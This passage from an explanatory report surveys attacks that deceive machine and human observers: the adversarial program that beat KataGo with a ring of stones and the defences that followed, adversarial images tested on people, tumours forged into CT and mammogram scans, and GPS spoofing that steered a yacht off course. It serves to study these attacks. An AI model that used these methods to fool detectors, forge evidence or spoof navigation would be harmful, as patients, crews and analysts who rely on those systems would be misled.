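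The comparison with nets is plausible but rests on judgement, because the flights compared the Jeep with and without patches but did not include a Jeep under a net. The TNO tests described earlier show that nets and foliage can lower a detector's score by about 30 points without any optimisation, and nets also hide vehicles from people. The patches in the desert had no effect from 400 feet.

RAND's team made a fuller comparison for radar. They simulated foot-wide corner reflectors, metal plates that return a strong echo, on top of military vehicles in radar images. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32, but recovered to 56 after they retrained it on images with reflectors. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. The bright spots would also draw an analyst's attention to the place the enemy wanted to hide.

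Zhang and colleagues' report covers only patches that hide objects, not those that produce false alarms. False alarms could exhaust the people who have to check them. The flights are several years old, but *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also says that many published attacks may fail in real-world situations. It adds that an attacker who can get into a computer network will often find it more practical to attack the AI system there.

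Patches are best suited to large parked aircraft. Adhikari and colleagues studied them because crews cannot quickly cover a plane with a net, and its outline may show through even when they do. A patch needs to cover only a small part of the wing or fuselage, the aircraft stays still, and the base's own drones can supply the training pictures. But the enemy has days to examine a parked aircraft, using people as well as software, and a patch that hides a bomber from a detector in one picture does not remove it from earlier pictures.

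## The Go program that beat champions and lost to a simple trick

Distance, viewing angle and ink all weaken a printed patch, so tests of patches cannot show how far an opponent could exploit a rare error without those obstacles. The clearest measurements come from the board game Go, where a program receives an exact record of the board instead of a camera image. Its failures can show how someone finds and repeats a rare error, but not how often a detector would make one.

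In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest Go program that anyone could download in 2022. It had beaten ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then explores possible continuations in steps called visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than about 128 visits per move, better than any human.

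### Training against a fixed copy

KataGo improved by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second network on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the second network's moves as examples. When this attacking program looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could enter any position into KataGo's network and read the output, but they did not use its weights in the attack, so it falls between a white-box and a black-box attack.

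A new network would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the team first trained the attacking program against early, weak versions. Whenever it was winning often enough, they switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more visits.

The attacking program first exploited a weakness in how KataGo handled the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer rules. Training the attacking program took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but could not beat KataGo at 32 visits or more. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacking program lost all 1,000 of its next games. They repeated the procedure against the patched version, which produced a much more damaging attack.

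### A ring of stones

The new attacking program starts by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. The attacking program then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, which took more than a hundred moves in one game the team analysed. KataGo could still save its stones, often by capturing the small group inside. Wang and colleagues think even someone with only a few months' experience might find the right move. But KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often until one move before it lost the ring.

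David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information from stone to stone round the ring and does not detect when it has come back to the start. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. In a test that fits this explanation, the team changed the colour of one stone, which broke a ring without affecting who was winning, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Rings are very uncommon in normal play, so few appeared in KataGo's training.

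| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacking program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 percentage points. Searching further helps KataGo, but 10 million visits already take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. They gave it a billion visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

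Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacking program took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later put the figure at 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The attacking program needed about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

### Beginners could beat it, and an amateur could copy it

The attacking program was bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server, which ranked it at about novice level. It beat KataGo only by steering the game towards the one kind of position that KataGo misjudged.

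Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go-playing AI using a simple trick*. He studied records of the attacking program's games and then won 14 out of 15 games against a top program. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* adds that he had no computer help while playing. His opponent was a customised version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on the same server, though press reports just call it KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

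The trick also worked on other programs. Without retraining, the attacking program won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat either program. Pelrine beat Leela Zero too, and other people have since used the ring against several more programs.

### Three defences and the attacks that followed

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacking program almost never beat KataGo when KataGo was allowed to search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacking program further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

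Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The table's last column compares the computing used for each attack, including any earlier attack it was built on, with the computing used to train the target program.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attack wins | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
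| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board stopped it from taking one back. In February 2024 Wu added examples of this attack and the newest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attack's win rate had dropped from 91% to zero, and that ring attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacking program for another 293 days of computing on one graphics chip, about 0.7% of the computing used to train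 KataGo by then. This produced the ring attack that won 75% of games.

For the second defence, the team spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against an attacking program and the attacking program against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attack, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. The defence helped somewhat. A separately trained attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original 2022 version beat the hardened one in 66% of games at equal search.

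Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to test whether the usual network design was to blame. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players and still lost to the ring, so the design was not to blame. The attack took more compute than the program's training, mainly because the team had trained the program only briefly. They now suspect self-play, because a program that faces only its own style of play may never learn what a different opponent would do.

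The rings in these attacks all pose much the same problem to people, and anyone who can beat one can almost certainly beat the others, but KataGo had to learn each variant separately. These results are from 2024, and the team did not test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing that May.

A similar pattern has since appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut the success rate of one attack from 91.2% to 16.2%, while accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A newly trained attack then found a different weak point.

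### Searching for rare failures

People had played and studied with KataGo for three years before anyone showed that the ring could beat it consistently. Wang and colleagues also tried simpler attacks, such as playing at random, filling in the edges of the board and mirroring KataGo's moves. None worked well once KataGo used as few as four visits.

Random testing can miss a detector's weaknesses in the same way. If one paint scheme in 10,000 hides a truck, as in the earlier example, testers would have to try about 30,000 random schemes for a 95% chance of finding one. An attacker who can see the detector's scores needs far fewer tries, because they can take a scheme that lowers the score a little and keep improving it.

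The choice of search method can matter as much as the number of tests. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compared ways to get illegal moves from models that generate game moves. The method that steered directly towards illegal moves always did best, usually by a wide margin, while an earlier published method did about as well as random moves. A developer who used only the earlier method could have concluded that a model was much safer than it was.

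Defenders can run such searches too, and they have the advantage of owning the software. Training an attacking program takes a lot of computation, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which skips training an opponent and looks for situations in which a program fails.

### Why the error could be repeated

KataGo's error was repeatable partly because Wang and colleagues could practise against a copy of it as much as they liked. The copy did not improve between games. Lost games used only computing time, and even they helped to train the attacking program.

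The attacking program could also trigger the failure at will. KataGo misjudged rings in general, in different places and with different stones around them, so the attacker did not have to reproduce one exact sequence of moves. It could also adjust its play because it saw every move KataGo made.

Other programs had the same weakness, but the attack worked much less often on them. The attacking program still predicted KataGo's replies when playing Leela Zero, so it kept preparing for moves that Leela Zero didn't make. Pelrine understood the idea behind the ring and could change his plan when a program did something unexpected. That probably helped him, but there is no published win rate for his games against Leela Zero to compare with the attacking program's 6.1%.

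### An enemy with few trials

An army trying to fool an enemy's detector usually has none of this freedom. Tochnyi located 130 strikes on trucks in May 2026. At that rate, a million trials would take about 650 years, if each strike counted as one trial. The army also cannot control what the camera records as precisely as a Go player can place a stone. A truck driver rarely knows that a drone is watching, let alone what score its software has given the truck.

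In other ways Go should have been easier to defend than a detector. Tseng and colleagues chose it partly because the programs are far stronger than people and because an attacker can only make legal moves. Someone painting a truck has many more options than the 361 points on a Go board. KataGo's record is therefore discouraging for anyone hoping to make a detector safe against every pattern, even though working patterns are harder to find outdoors.

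Captured equipment could provide the missing copy. The attack on KataGo needed only the network's inputs and outputs, so engineers with a working drone might show its camera thousands of pictures and record the outputs. They would learn less if the drone showed only its final detections, without scores, and nothing about the detector if it ran on a remote server. The copy would also go out of date. After Wang and colleagues retrained their attacking program for a newer KataGo, its win rate against the old version fell from 97% to 56%, so an attack tuned to one version can be much less effective against another.

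An army that has not captured a drone can practise on public models and hope that the trick also works on the enemy's. This may be more likely if the enemy's developers started from the same networks or pictures. But the Go attack won only a few percent of games against programs it had not trained against, and the aerial decals described earlier worked well on some unfamiliar models and hardly at all on others. A public model is more useful for finding a general weakness, such as trouble with broken outlines, than for computing a finished pattern.

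Strikes can then help an army choose between designs because, unlike outside observers, it knows how many painted and plain trucks it sent out. Suppose that drones hit 20% of plain trucks in a month and 10% of painted ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the army would need about 200 trucks of each kind, on similar roads and in similar weather. Gathering this data would be far too slow for adjusting a pattern pixel by pixel, but it could be enough to pick the best of three or four designs made on a public model.

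The other side can respond with an update, as Wu did after Wang and colleagues gave him records of the games that KataGo lost. But a detector that misses a truck produces no record of the miss, so its owners have to learn about the truck from another sensor, a person watching the video, or troops on the ground.

If a trick succeeds at rate a for L days before an update stops it, and the enemy then needs D days to find another, its average success rate over the whole cycle is

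a × L / (L + D)

A pattern that works 60% of the time, lasts 30 days and takes 60 days to replace has an average success rate of 20%. If the defenders take 120 days to notice and respond instead of 30, the same pattern averages 40%.

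## Altered photographs and scans shown to people and machines

A beginner at Go could see the danger that KataGo missed, so a trick found by searching for a machine's mistakes may not fool people. Board games are a poor guide to eyesight, however, and hardly anyone has tested the same military disguise on both an analyst and a detector. Psychologists, computer scientists and radiologists have compared people and machines using medical scans and photographs of everyday objects. Some made slight changes to pixels, chosen to cause a neural network to make errors. Others added or erased the thing the observer was looking for, which fooled people far more often.

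### Cats and dogs in a fifteenth of a second

Researchers can't calculate an attack on a human brain as they would on a neural network, because they don't have the equivalent of the network's weights. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) instead relied on transfer, in which alterations designed to fool some networks also fool other observers. They gave ten convolutional networks an extra layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does, and searched for alterations that fooled all ten. An alteration could change each pixel's value by at most 32 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The team judged this large enough for people to notice but too small to turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog.

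Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds. Flashing noise patterns followed, to limit how long the brain could process the image. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to classify it as a cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. For comparison, they also saw pictures with the alteration turned upside down, which added the same amount of disturbance but in the wrong places.

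The alterations fooled two other networks, which the team had kept out of the search, in 57% to 89% of attempts, depending on the pictures. When the alterations were turned upside down, they had almost no effect on those networks.

People also made more mistakes, but the paper gives the size of the effect only in graphs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an average error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the alterations were the right way up than when they were upside down. It appears to describe the same experiment, since the group sizes match and all seven of the earlier authors took part.

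The alterations did not affect everyone. Many participants judged more than one type of picture, which produced 91 sets of results. The longer version of *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* reports that accuracy was lower with the alterations than with the same alterations turned upside down in 61 of these sets, compared with about 45 expected by chance.

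A further test showed that the alterations did more than make pictures harder to see. The team altered pictures of unrelated objects, such as an aeroplane, towards "dog" or "cat", then asked people to choose between those two answers. People chose the answer the alteration favoured more often than chance. The bias was clear in fast answers, but the team could not detect it in slow ones.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the alterations do not fool people who have unlimited time to look. Their evidence was thin. They invited readers to look at the examples and emailed 13 participants about a single picture of a spider. They offered two possible explanations. The brain has many connections from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, and these may correct the error given enough time. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as easy to fool, but with alterations that nobody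 can find by attacking ordinary networks.

### The same kind of trick without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the alterations and 8.9% with upside-down versions of them. The 4.6-point gap is at the low end of the range for pictures that people saw for a fifteenth of a second, so extra time seems to have helped less than the 2018 paper suggests. The comparison is rough because the people were different and only one pair of animals was tested. The researchers also accept that the alteration may have caused some of the errors by covering a revealing part of the animal, which an upside-down version would leave visible.

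They then tried much smaller alterations, of 2 to 16 steps. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In the strictest test, with 389 people, the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. One version was altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. Participants were asked on some trials which version looked more like a cat and on others which looked more like the other class, so simply preferring the less distorted picture would not have helped them.

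When the alteration changed pixels by at most 2 steps, people chose the version it favoured 52% of the time. A network not used to make the alterations chose that version 85.3% of the time. Over all four sizes of alteration, the human bias was between 5 and 7 percentage points. With this many participants, the bias is very unlikely to be luck, but the task was designed to reveal tiny influences. People made few errors when naming the object in a single altered picture, even at 16 steps.

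Signal detection theory, the standard model of such choices, gives a rough idea of what 52% would mean for an analyst. Suppose that each picture gives the observer an amount of evidence that varies at random along a bell curve, and that the observer picks the picture with more. If the alteration adds d standard deviations of evidence, then

share of choices = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A share of 52% gives a d of about 0.07. An analyst who normally misses 5% of trucks would miss about 5.8% if an alteration took that much evidence away from every truck. The real increase would probably be smaller still, because trucks differ from one another far more than two versions of one photograph do.

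The type of network used to make an alteration also mattered. When 396 people compared alterations made with a convolutional network and with a transformer, they picked the transformer's as closer to the target about 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformer's alterations tended to follow edges in the picture, and the transformer relied somewhat more on shape than the convolutional network did, as people do. Transformers, the newer type of network, may therefore be slightly more useful for fooling people, though the effects are still small.

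### Guessing the machine's label

A person can also see why a machine went wrong without making the same mistake. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. They recruited about 1,800 people for eight experiments. In the first, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as things like "bagel" or "pinwheel". When offered the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

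The result held for tricks closer to military ones. One experiment used photographs with a small patch of noise in a corner, which led a network to label a daisy as a jaguar. Another used computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture, including an orange that a network could classify as a power drill or a missile. In these experiments, 87% and 83% of participants, respectively, did better than chance. Those figures are shares of people, not of correct answers, and they include people who did only slightly better than chance.

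Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers argued in a reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), that much of this agreement comes from educated guesses. If a picture is an orange-yellow blob, "bagel" is a better guess than most of the alternatives. In five experiments, they varied the pictures, the answer choices and the method of attack. Once they controlled for these, agreement between people and networks fell to nearly chance.

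Zhou and Firestone had doubted that people could decipher tiny changes spread over every pixel. But they proposed that people would tend to see the false object if the alteration was visible and worked from different viewpoints and on different networks. This would matter for patches, which have to be coarse enough for a drone's camera to pick up. However, Dujmović and his colleagues found that people seldom agreed with the label, even when several networks assigned it with high confidence. Many military patches also have no false object to see, because their designers only want the detector to report nothing.

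Neither study shows that people mistook one thing for another. A participant who guesses that a machine labeled an orange as a drill still knows that it is an orange. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing a dog in a cloud without believing that there is a dog in the sky. The networks in these experiments had to pick a label from a fixed list and could not make this distinction. A detector is slightly less constrained, since it can also return no detections.

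### Small changes that people do fall for

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found small changes to pictures that strongly affect people, although roughly the first four years of this research had suggested that such changes hardly affect them. They used networks adversarially trained to resist altered pictures to search for changes that would make a picture of one animal look like another.

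The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose from nine kinds of animal. At the largest change in the main range, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size made using an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no effect.

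The limit was a total difference of 30 on a scale where two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly over the picture, this is about 20 steps out of 255 for each colour value. That is ten times the smallest alteration that Veerabadran and colleagues tested, so alterations described as "small" vary widely in size. But 20 steps is still within the 32 that Elsayed and colleagues allowed, so the greater effect probably came more from the kind of network than from the amount of change.

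A likely explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that only look like noise. To change such a network's answer, an alteration has to resemble the new animal, and people respond to that resemblance too. More training of this kind does not always help. Networks trained against very small changes predicted human mistakes poorly, while those trained against the largest changes were less efficient than those trained against medium-sized ones.

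Increasing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. A careful analyst would look for much longer, and the experiment cannot show what people would have reported after a minute. The images had to be changed about twice as much for people to make as many errors as a network of the same kind.

The finding complicates the case for adversarial training. A detector that resists meaningless patterns is harder to fool, but an attacker can use a similar network to design changes that also fool people. Training such a network took about eight days on four powerful graphics chips, and producing 100 altered pictures took less than five minutes on one chip.

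*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses networks to find pictures on which people disagree. It generates images that lie on a network's border between two categories, on the theory that different people will see different things in them. The paper reports that a limited amount of data on people's answers was enough to match networks to these differences. An attacker could in principle use this method to tailor a picture to a particular observer. It could also help a defence team, because a picture that analysts disagree about deserves a second look.

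### Tumours added to and erased from CT scans

A forger can deceive an observer without exploiting a quirk in the observer. Mirsky and colleagues showed this in *CT-GAN* (2019) by tampering with CT scans, which combine hundreds of X-ray slices into a picture of the body. Their software cut out a small cube of lung tissue and blanked its centre. A generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones, then filled the gap. The software added noise like the scanner's and put the cube back.

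One version of the network had trained on lung nodules 10 to 16 mm wide, so it filled the gap with a likely tumour. Another had trained on tiny harmless nodules, so it filled the gap with healthy-looking tissue. Both versions used the tissue around the gap to make the new part fit.

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 80 complete scans without knowing that some were forgeries. A cancer-detection program that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 analysed the same scans. Thirty scans had tumours added, 30 had every tumour erased, and 20 were untouched. On the untouched scans, the radiologists and the program were almost always right.

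| Reader | Erased tumours: scans read as clear | Added tumours: scans read as cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Software | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

These counts come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives a 95.8% success rate for erasing tumours and describes the software as completely fooled. Neither claim matches the table, in which the software still found cancer in four of the 30 patients. These discrepancies do not change the conclusion that the forgeries fooled nearly everyone.

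The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan, nearly 10,000 times as long as the people in the 2018 experiment had for each picture. They recommended follow-up for all the added tumours, and immediate surgery or a biopsy for about a third. Only one noticed anything odd, a little noise where the team had erased a tumour. The researchers suggest that people who are searching hard for one thing can overlook another, even when it is in plain view.

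A second opinion would have helped little. At least 21 of the 30 scans with erased tumours fooled all three radiologists, as did at least 29 of the 30 with added tumours. These minimums assume that no two radiologists caught the same forgery. In the earlier example with trucks, a second analyst caught nearly two thirds of what the first had missed. That advantage depends on analysts seeing different things in the same evidence, and it largely disappears when the evidence is false and convincing.

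### What a warning changed

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them forgeries. They reported that the success rate fell from 99.2% to 70% for added tumours, but only from 95.8% to 90% for erased ones. The radiologist with five years' experience noticed a pattern that revealed several of the added tumours as fake.

Erased tumours were harder to detect than added ones because they left nothing suspicious to examine. The three radiologists judged 30 places where the team had erased a tumour and recognised two. They also suspected tampering in five of 23 untouched places. In this small sample, their suspicions did not indicate where a tumour had been. When they could examine an added tumour directly, they told real from fake 61% of the time.

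Poor forgeries are much easier to catch. In a separate test, the team copied real tumours and pasted them into healthy scans without fitting them to the surrounding tissue. The radiologist who had spotted the pattern identified all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. A warning may therefore help radiologists catch crude forgeries but do little against skilful ones.

Forgeries are rare outside experiments, so most of the alarms that warned readers raise there could be false. Suppose one image in 1,000 is a forgery, and an analyst spots 60% of forgeries but wrongly suspects 5% of genuine images. For every 1,000 images, the analyst will on average flag 0.6 forgeries and 50 genuine images. Only about one alarm in 84 will be right, and few analysts would keep raising alarms if they were wrong so often. Mirsky and colleagues similarly expected that radiologists might choose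 not to report a suspicion if they were likely to be wrong.

### Mammograms and five breast specialists

In a larger study, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) asked specialists to look for forgeries in breast X-rays. They trained a diagnostic network on images from 1,284 women, then trained two generators to add cancerous tissue to healthy images or remove it from images with cancer.

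The network had correctly classified 44 of 74 images with cancer and 319 of 364 healthy images. After the team removed the cancerous tissue from the 44 images, the network classified 42 of them as healthy. Adding cancerous tissue to the 319 healthy images made it report cancer in 209. The forgeries reversed 69.1% of the network's correct answers.

Removing cancer thus fooled this network more often than adding it, the opposite of what happened with the CT program. Which kind of forgery works better probably depends on the generator and the program. The network was also only modestly accurate on unaltered images, where it missed 40% of the real cancers. It separated forged "cancer" from forged "healthy" images better than it separated the real ones, scoring 0.94 against 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The generators seem to have produced unusually clear examples of the features the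 network used to classify images.

Five breast specialists, with less than one year to 14 years of experience, marked 436 images, half of them forgeries, as real, not real or unsure. Each identified between 29% and 71% of the forgeries. This range is wide enough that an organisation could learn a lot by testing its own readers, but five people are too few to show whether experience helps.

The specialists then studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its forged version and the difference between them, without explanation. In the next test, on new images, the two most experienced specialists became significantly worse at recognising real images as real, while the other three did not change significantly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the examples confused the first two. As with the CT scans, learning that forgeries exist led some experts to doubt genuine images.

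The percentages for the network and the specialists measure different things. The network had to give a diagnosis, while the specialists only had to judge whether an image was real, knowing that some might not be. A radiologist who failed to recognise a forgery would probably have diagnosed from it, but this was not tested. The CT study is better evidence about the mistakes experts make in ordinary work, because its radiologists gave diagnoses and at first suspected nothing.

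### Exploiting a model or forging the evidence

The table brings together the experiments in which people had to name or diagnose what they saw.

| Alteration | Time to look | People | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern from ordinary networks, up to 32 steps | 63 or 71 ms | 38 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the pattern upside down |
| The same kind of pattern | No limit | 50 | 4.6 points more errors than with the pattern upside down |
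| Change found with adversarially trained networks | 200 ms | 119 | About 90% of answers no longer name the original animal |
| Tumour added to a CT scan | About 10 minutes | 3 | Cancer reported in 89 of 90 readings |
| Tumour erased from a CT scan | About 10 minutes | 3 | Scan read as clear in 81 of 90 readings |

What the alteration did to the picture mattered more than viewing time, which explains little of the difference. The radiologists had by far the longest to look and made the most mistakes, while people who saw ordinary adversarial pictures for a fraction of a second were usually right.

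An alteration made using an ordinary network changes details that the network uses but people mostly ignore. In an altered photograph of a dog, the outline, eyes and fur are still there for anyone with time to look. A forger removes or replaces the details that the observer would have used. If the forger erases a tumour from every slice of a scan, a radiologist who looks longer will still see only what appears to be healthy tissue. The radiologist can reason soundly and still reach the wrong answer, as can an observer looking at a well-built dummy tank.

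The changes that Gaziv and colleagues found fall in between. They are small and come from attacking a network, but they apparently work on people by adding features of another animal. If most people now see a cat, it may seem odd to say that they are wrong. Elsayed and colleagues faced the same problem and had to rely on people's unhurried judgement to decide what a picture showed. In a hospital or a war, whether there is a tumour in the patient or a truck on the road does not depend on anyone's judgement.

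The difference also affects which observer an army should prefer. In the earlier formula, E = (1 − q)e + qa, a pattern that fooled only the detector soon made it worse than the analyst. Suppose instead that a forgery fools both 90% of the time, and that the enemy forges one truck image in ten. A detector that ordinarily misses 1% of trucks then misses 9.9%, and an analyst who ordinarily misses 5% misses 13.5%. When a is the same for both, the observer that is better on untouched images stays better however many images the enemy forges. Having a person check the machine therefore protects much better against an exploit than against a forgery.

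Tricks that fool machines and tricks that fool people may become harder to tell apart. Veerabadran and colleagues cite evidence that networks become more resistant to small alterations as their training sets grow. If detectors come to rely on the same features as people, meaningless patterns should fool them less often, and the tricks that still fool them should also fool people more often.

### From clinics to aerial pictures

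None of these experiments used surveillance images. The photographs showed one large animal or object in the middle of the screen, and participants only had to name it. An analyst has to find a truck that may be a few dozen pixels wide in a picture of a whole district. During the search, the analyst's eyes rest on each spot for perhaps a quarter of a second, so the results from short viewing times may apply even when the analyst has an hour for the whole image. Once the analyst has found something and zoomed in, the results without a time limit are a better guide.

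The attackers in these studies also changed the image file, which is much harder in war than in a laboratory. Painting a truck cannot reproduce a precise change to every pixel. The CT and mammogram forgeries also require access to the file, which was easy to get at the hospital Mirsky's team tested. With the hospital's permission, the team hid a small computer between a CT scanner and the network in 30 seconds, and found that scans crossed the network without encryption. Military video links are usually better protected, and an attacker who did get in could erase the truck from the image, so they would have little reason to add a subtle pattern instead.

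Erasing a truck convincingly from a photograph is probably no harder than erasing a tumour from a CT scan. The network that forged the CT scans was small by current standards and was trained to add tumours using only 169 real examples. Image generators can already add nets and foliage to pictures of military vehicles, and similar software can replace a vehicle with empty road. Video is harder to forge than a still image because the road has to look right in every frame and from every angle.

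Military analysts also have advantages that the radiologists in these studies lacked. Zhou and colleagues point out that doctors ordinarily have notes, earlier scans and the patient's history, which can expose an image that does not belong. Armies can compare a drone's video with satellite pictures, radar and reports from the ground. A forger who controls one of these sources will seldom control the others, although this only helps if somebody compares them before the strike. Military analysts also expect deception, so the better comparison is with the radiologists who were warned, and they still missed about 90% of the erased tumours.

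Digital signatures would protect against altered files better than warnings would. If a camera signs each picture with a secret key, software can detect any later change, however convincing it looks. The standard format for medical scans already allows this, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any hospital system use it. A signature doesn't protect against a dummy tank or a camouflage net, because the camera records the disguised scene accurately and the file is never altered.

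Researchers could measure how well these results carry over by adapting the design of *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), in which ten radiologists read the same 720 breast examinations, but with a different amount of blur for each radiologist. Analysts could search the same aerial scenes, with a given truck bare for one analyst, under a net for another, carrying a printed patch for a third and digitally erased for a fourth. No analyst would see a scene twice, and a detector could process every version. The experiment would give miss rates for people and software on the same trucks, and repeating it with a warning to the analysts would show how many false alarms their extra suspicion causes.

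## False satellite-navigation signals and the crews who trusted them

Civilian satellite-navigation signals usually carry no digital signature, and their format is public, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate, or spoof, them. A ship's officer cannot examine the spoofed signals directly, as an observer could examine a dummy tank. The officer sees only a symbol on an electronic chart, which looks the same whether the position is true or false.

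### Position from arrival times

Each satellite of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal. A receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. But an error of a millionth of a second in the receiver's own clock would make every distance wrong by 300 m, so the receiver has to work out that error too. For each satellite,

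measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

The receiver's three coordinates and its clock error make four unknowns, so it needs at least four satellites.

A spoofer transmits a copy of each satellite's signal and shifts the timing of each copy to fit a false position. To make a ship appear 100 m further east, the signal from a satellite 30° above the eastern horizon must seem to have travelled 87 m less, so the copy must arrive 0.29 millionths of a second early. The spoofer can send it early because the signal's contents are highly predictable. The copy for a satellite at the same height in the west must arrive late by the same amount. Delaying every copy equally would change only the clock error, not the position.

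Jamming is simpler than spoofing. It covers the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position and the crew can usually tell that something is wrong, whereas a spoofed receiver still seems to be working. Attackers often use both, as Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*. Strong jamming makes a receiver lose the real satellites, and when it searches for them again it finds the stronger counterfeit signals. A more careful attacker matches the counterfeits to the real signals and slowly raises their power, so the receiver never loses its position.

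### Steering against a false current

Todd Humphreys, the Texas engineer who commented on the striped trucks, and his group tested the careful method in June 2013 aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65 m yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. About 30 miles off Italy, two of his students aimed a briefcase-sized transmitter at the yacht's two GPS antennas, according to his university's Cockrell School of Engineering.

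The method, which Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, describe in detail, uses the crew's own corrections to move the ship. Let e be the yacht's true distance to the right of its planned line, and m the offset that the spoofer subtracts. Then

displayed distance = e − m

The captain steers to keep the displayed distance from the planned line close to zero, so the yacht's real distance from the line becomes roughly equal to the false offset. If the spoofer makes the yacht appear to slip 50 m to the left, the captain steers right until the chart shows the yacht back on its line. By then it is really 50 m to the right.

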